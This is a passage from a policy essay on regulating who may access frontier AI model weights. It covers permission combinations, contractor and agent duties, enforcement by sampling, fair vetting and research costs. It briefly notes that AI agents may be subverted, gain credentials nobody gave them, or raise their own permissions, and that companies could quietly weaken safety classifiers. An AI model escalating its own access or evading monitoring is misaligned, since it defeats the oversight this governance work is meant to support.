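In principle, a cloud contractor who administers the servers needs the strictest duties, since control of the servers might allow them to copy the weights. Hurel and colleagues describe access to infrastructure as the hardest to detect and revoke, and warn that an attacker could hijack the servers to run the model. But the contractor may maintain machines for hundreds of customers without knowing which machines hold a frontier model. The cloud company employs the contractor, so the developer can require a background check only through a contract.

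Confidential computing could prevent the contractor from reading the weights, in which case the strictest duties might be excessive. A regulator would then need to decide whether the protection works, and couldn't do so from a grid alone. The right duties depend on what the contractor can actually access, which can't be determined from the job title.

### When minor permissions add up

An engineer might be able to schedule backups, choose where they go, and silence security alerts during maintenance. None of these permissions includes reading the weights, but together they may let the engineer send a copy to an outside machine without triggering an alert. A company that assessed each permission separately could place all three under the Basic level and miss the combined risk.

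A law can't easily list every dangerous combination of permissions. With 30 permissions, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Hurel and colleagues warn that access which looks low-risk can enable a more serious attack. Kembery and colleagues add that the categories of access overlap, because someone with access to one part of a model may be able to work out another.

The highest-score rule in MAIAM has the same weakness. A model that scores 2 on all four measures stays in the middle tier, even if being fairly capable, fairly autonomous and in a fairly sensitive field makes it more dangerous than any single score suggests.

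A better rule would classify an account by the worst thing its owner could do with all its permissions combined. The company would have to hire testers to log in as an ordinary engineer and try to get the weights out, a kind of security test that the IAPS guide recommends. These tests would find some dangerous combinations of permissions, but they can't prove that no others exist. For an AI agent, the testers would also have to account for credentials that nobody gave it.

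### Who should owe each duty?

A law also has to assign each duty to either the person with access or the company that grants it. Some duties, such as keeping good logs, depend on the developer, while others, such as not sharing a password, depend on the evaluator. This table divides the grid's duties by who can carry them out.

| Duty | The person | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Answers truthfully | Pays for it, decides by a deadline and explains a refusal |
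| Account and logs | Never shares a login | Keeps complete logs |
| End date | Deletes any material they still hold | Closes the account on time |
| Approval by two people | Reads a request before approving it | Blocks the action until both approve |
| Incident report | Tells the company immediately | Tells the regulator within the deadline |
| Outside audit | Answers the auditor's questions | Opens its records and fixes faults |

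The company should bear most of the legal risk, since it decides how many people get access and how much to spend on security. An engineer who could go to prison for accidentally exposing a file would have a strong reason to hide the mistake. Personal penalties make more sense for theft, lying in a background check, or deliberately bypassing a control.

AI agents can't owe legal duties, so the company has to be responsible for what they do. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that AI systems vary in trustworthiness, as people do, and that outsiders could subvert them. An agent has no employment history or bank account to check. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that the US government instead test agents before deployment in high-stakes work, then keep testing and monitoring them. The IAPS guide also recommends that developers report whether an agent can run commands,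 change code without human review, or increase its own permissions.

### Could a regulator enforce these duties?

Regulators can't see who uses a model inside a company, so a developer could leave people off its reports. Regulators could look for omissions by checking a random sample of accounts. If 5% of a company's privileged accounts are missing from the register it gave the regulator, an inspector who picks 60 privileged accounts at random from the server records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing accounts, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. This works only if the server records are complete, and a chief executive with a secret copy of a model would presumably keep it off those records too.

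Employees might know about such a copy. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting people who disclose any kind of catastrophic risk, whereas California covers only particular kinds. It also recommends protecting people who report suspected breaches of state or federal law. With that protection, if the law required companies to register privileged users, an employee who discovered an unregistered user could report the breach without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

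Companies might also relabel access to avoid the stricter duties, for example by calling routine internal use "testing" or describing a business partner as an auditor. Kembery and Reed warn that vague definitions of terms such as "trusted third-parties" would leave loopholes. Under Toh and Jain's sensible rule for models, a developer's stated purpose can never put a model in a lower tier than its capability requires.

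To treat people similarly, a law could ignore their job titles and check whether their accounts let them get answers that the public version would refuse, change what other users receive, or obtain the weights. A company could still weaken its classifiers slightly and claim that they were on. To catch this, a regulator could send the same harmful requests to the internal and public versions and compare how many each answers. Companies would probably find other loopholes, but these would be harder to exploit than a job title.

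### Would vetting discriminate by nationality?

Stricter duties at higher levels of access could exclude foreign researchers, especially if the law required government clearances. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, warns that the work will often require clearances that only US citizens can obtain. A private developer that adopted the same standard would lose many of its researchers. Anthropic's foreign staff similarly lost access under the export order of June 2026.

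An ordinary background check can cover everyone's identity, criminal record, finances and conflicts of interest, including ties to foreign governments, without needing a citizenship rule. Applicants who are refused should get reasons and a chance to appeal to someone outside the company. Labrador's surge report recommends faster clearances with consistent standards that depend on the risk.

This reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it. Officials may find it easier to check records in Ohio than in Iran, and an applicant can't make a foreign government cooperate. A neutral rule that treats missing information as a reason to refuse access will still exclude people from some countries far more often than people from others.

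### Would heavy duties shut out independent researchers?

The cost would burden small research groups most. If background checks, secure computers and audits cost $50,000 a year (an invented figure), they would take 25% of the budget of a group with $200,000, but 0.1% of a developer's $50 million security budget. Kembery and colleagues worry about delays to safety research, which would matter most while current models are still safe enough to study. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restrictions on frontier models concentrate capability in fewer hands, and their upper two tiers would require structured access for auditors.

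A guarantee of access is of little use if nobody knows how to qualify. The US executive order of June 2026 allows "trusted partners" to use frontier models early, but government agencies choose the partners through an internal process. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a project to strengthen the order with independent assessment and published criteria.

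A regulator could make the burden much lighter by letting one background check count for every developer and setting a deadline for decisions. Evaluators could also work on the developer's computers instead of building secure systems of their own. Someone would still have to pay for the checks, and if each developer paid for those on its own evaluators, it would have a financial reason to admit fewer of them. A levy on all large developers would avoid this, because the amount a developer owed wouldn't depend on how many evaluators it admitted.
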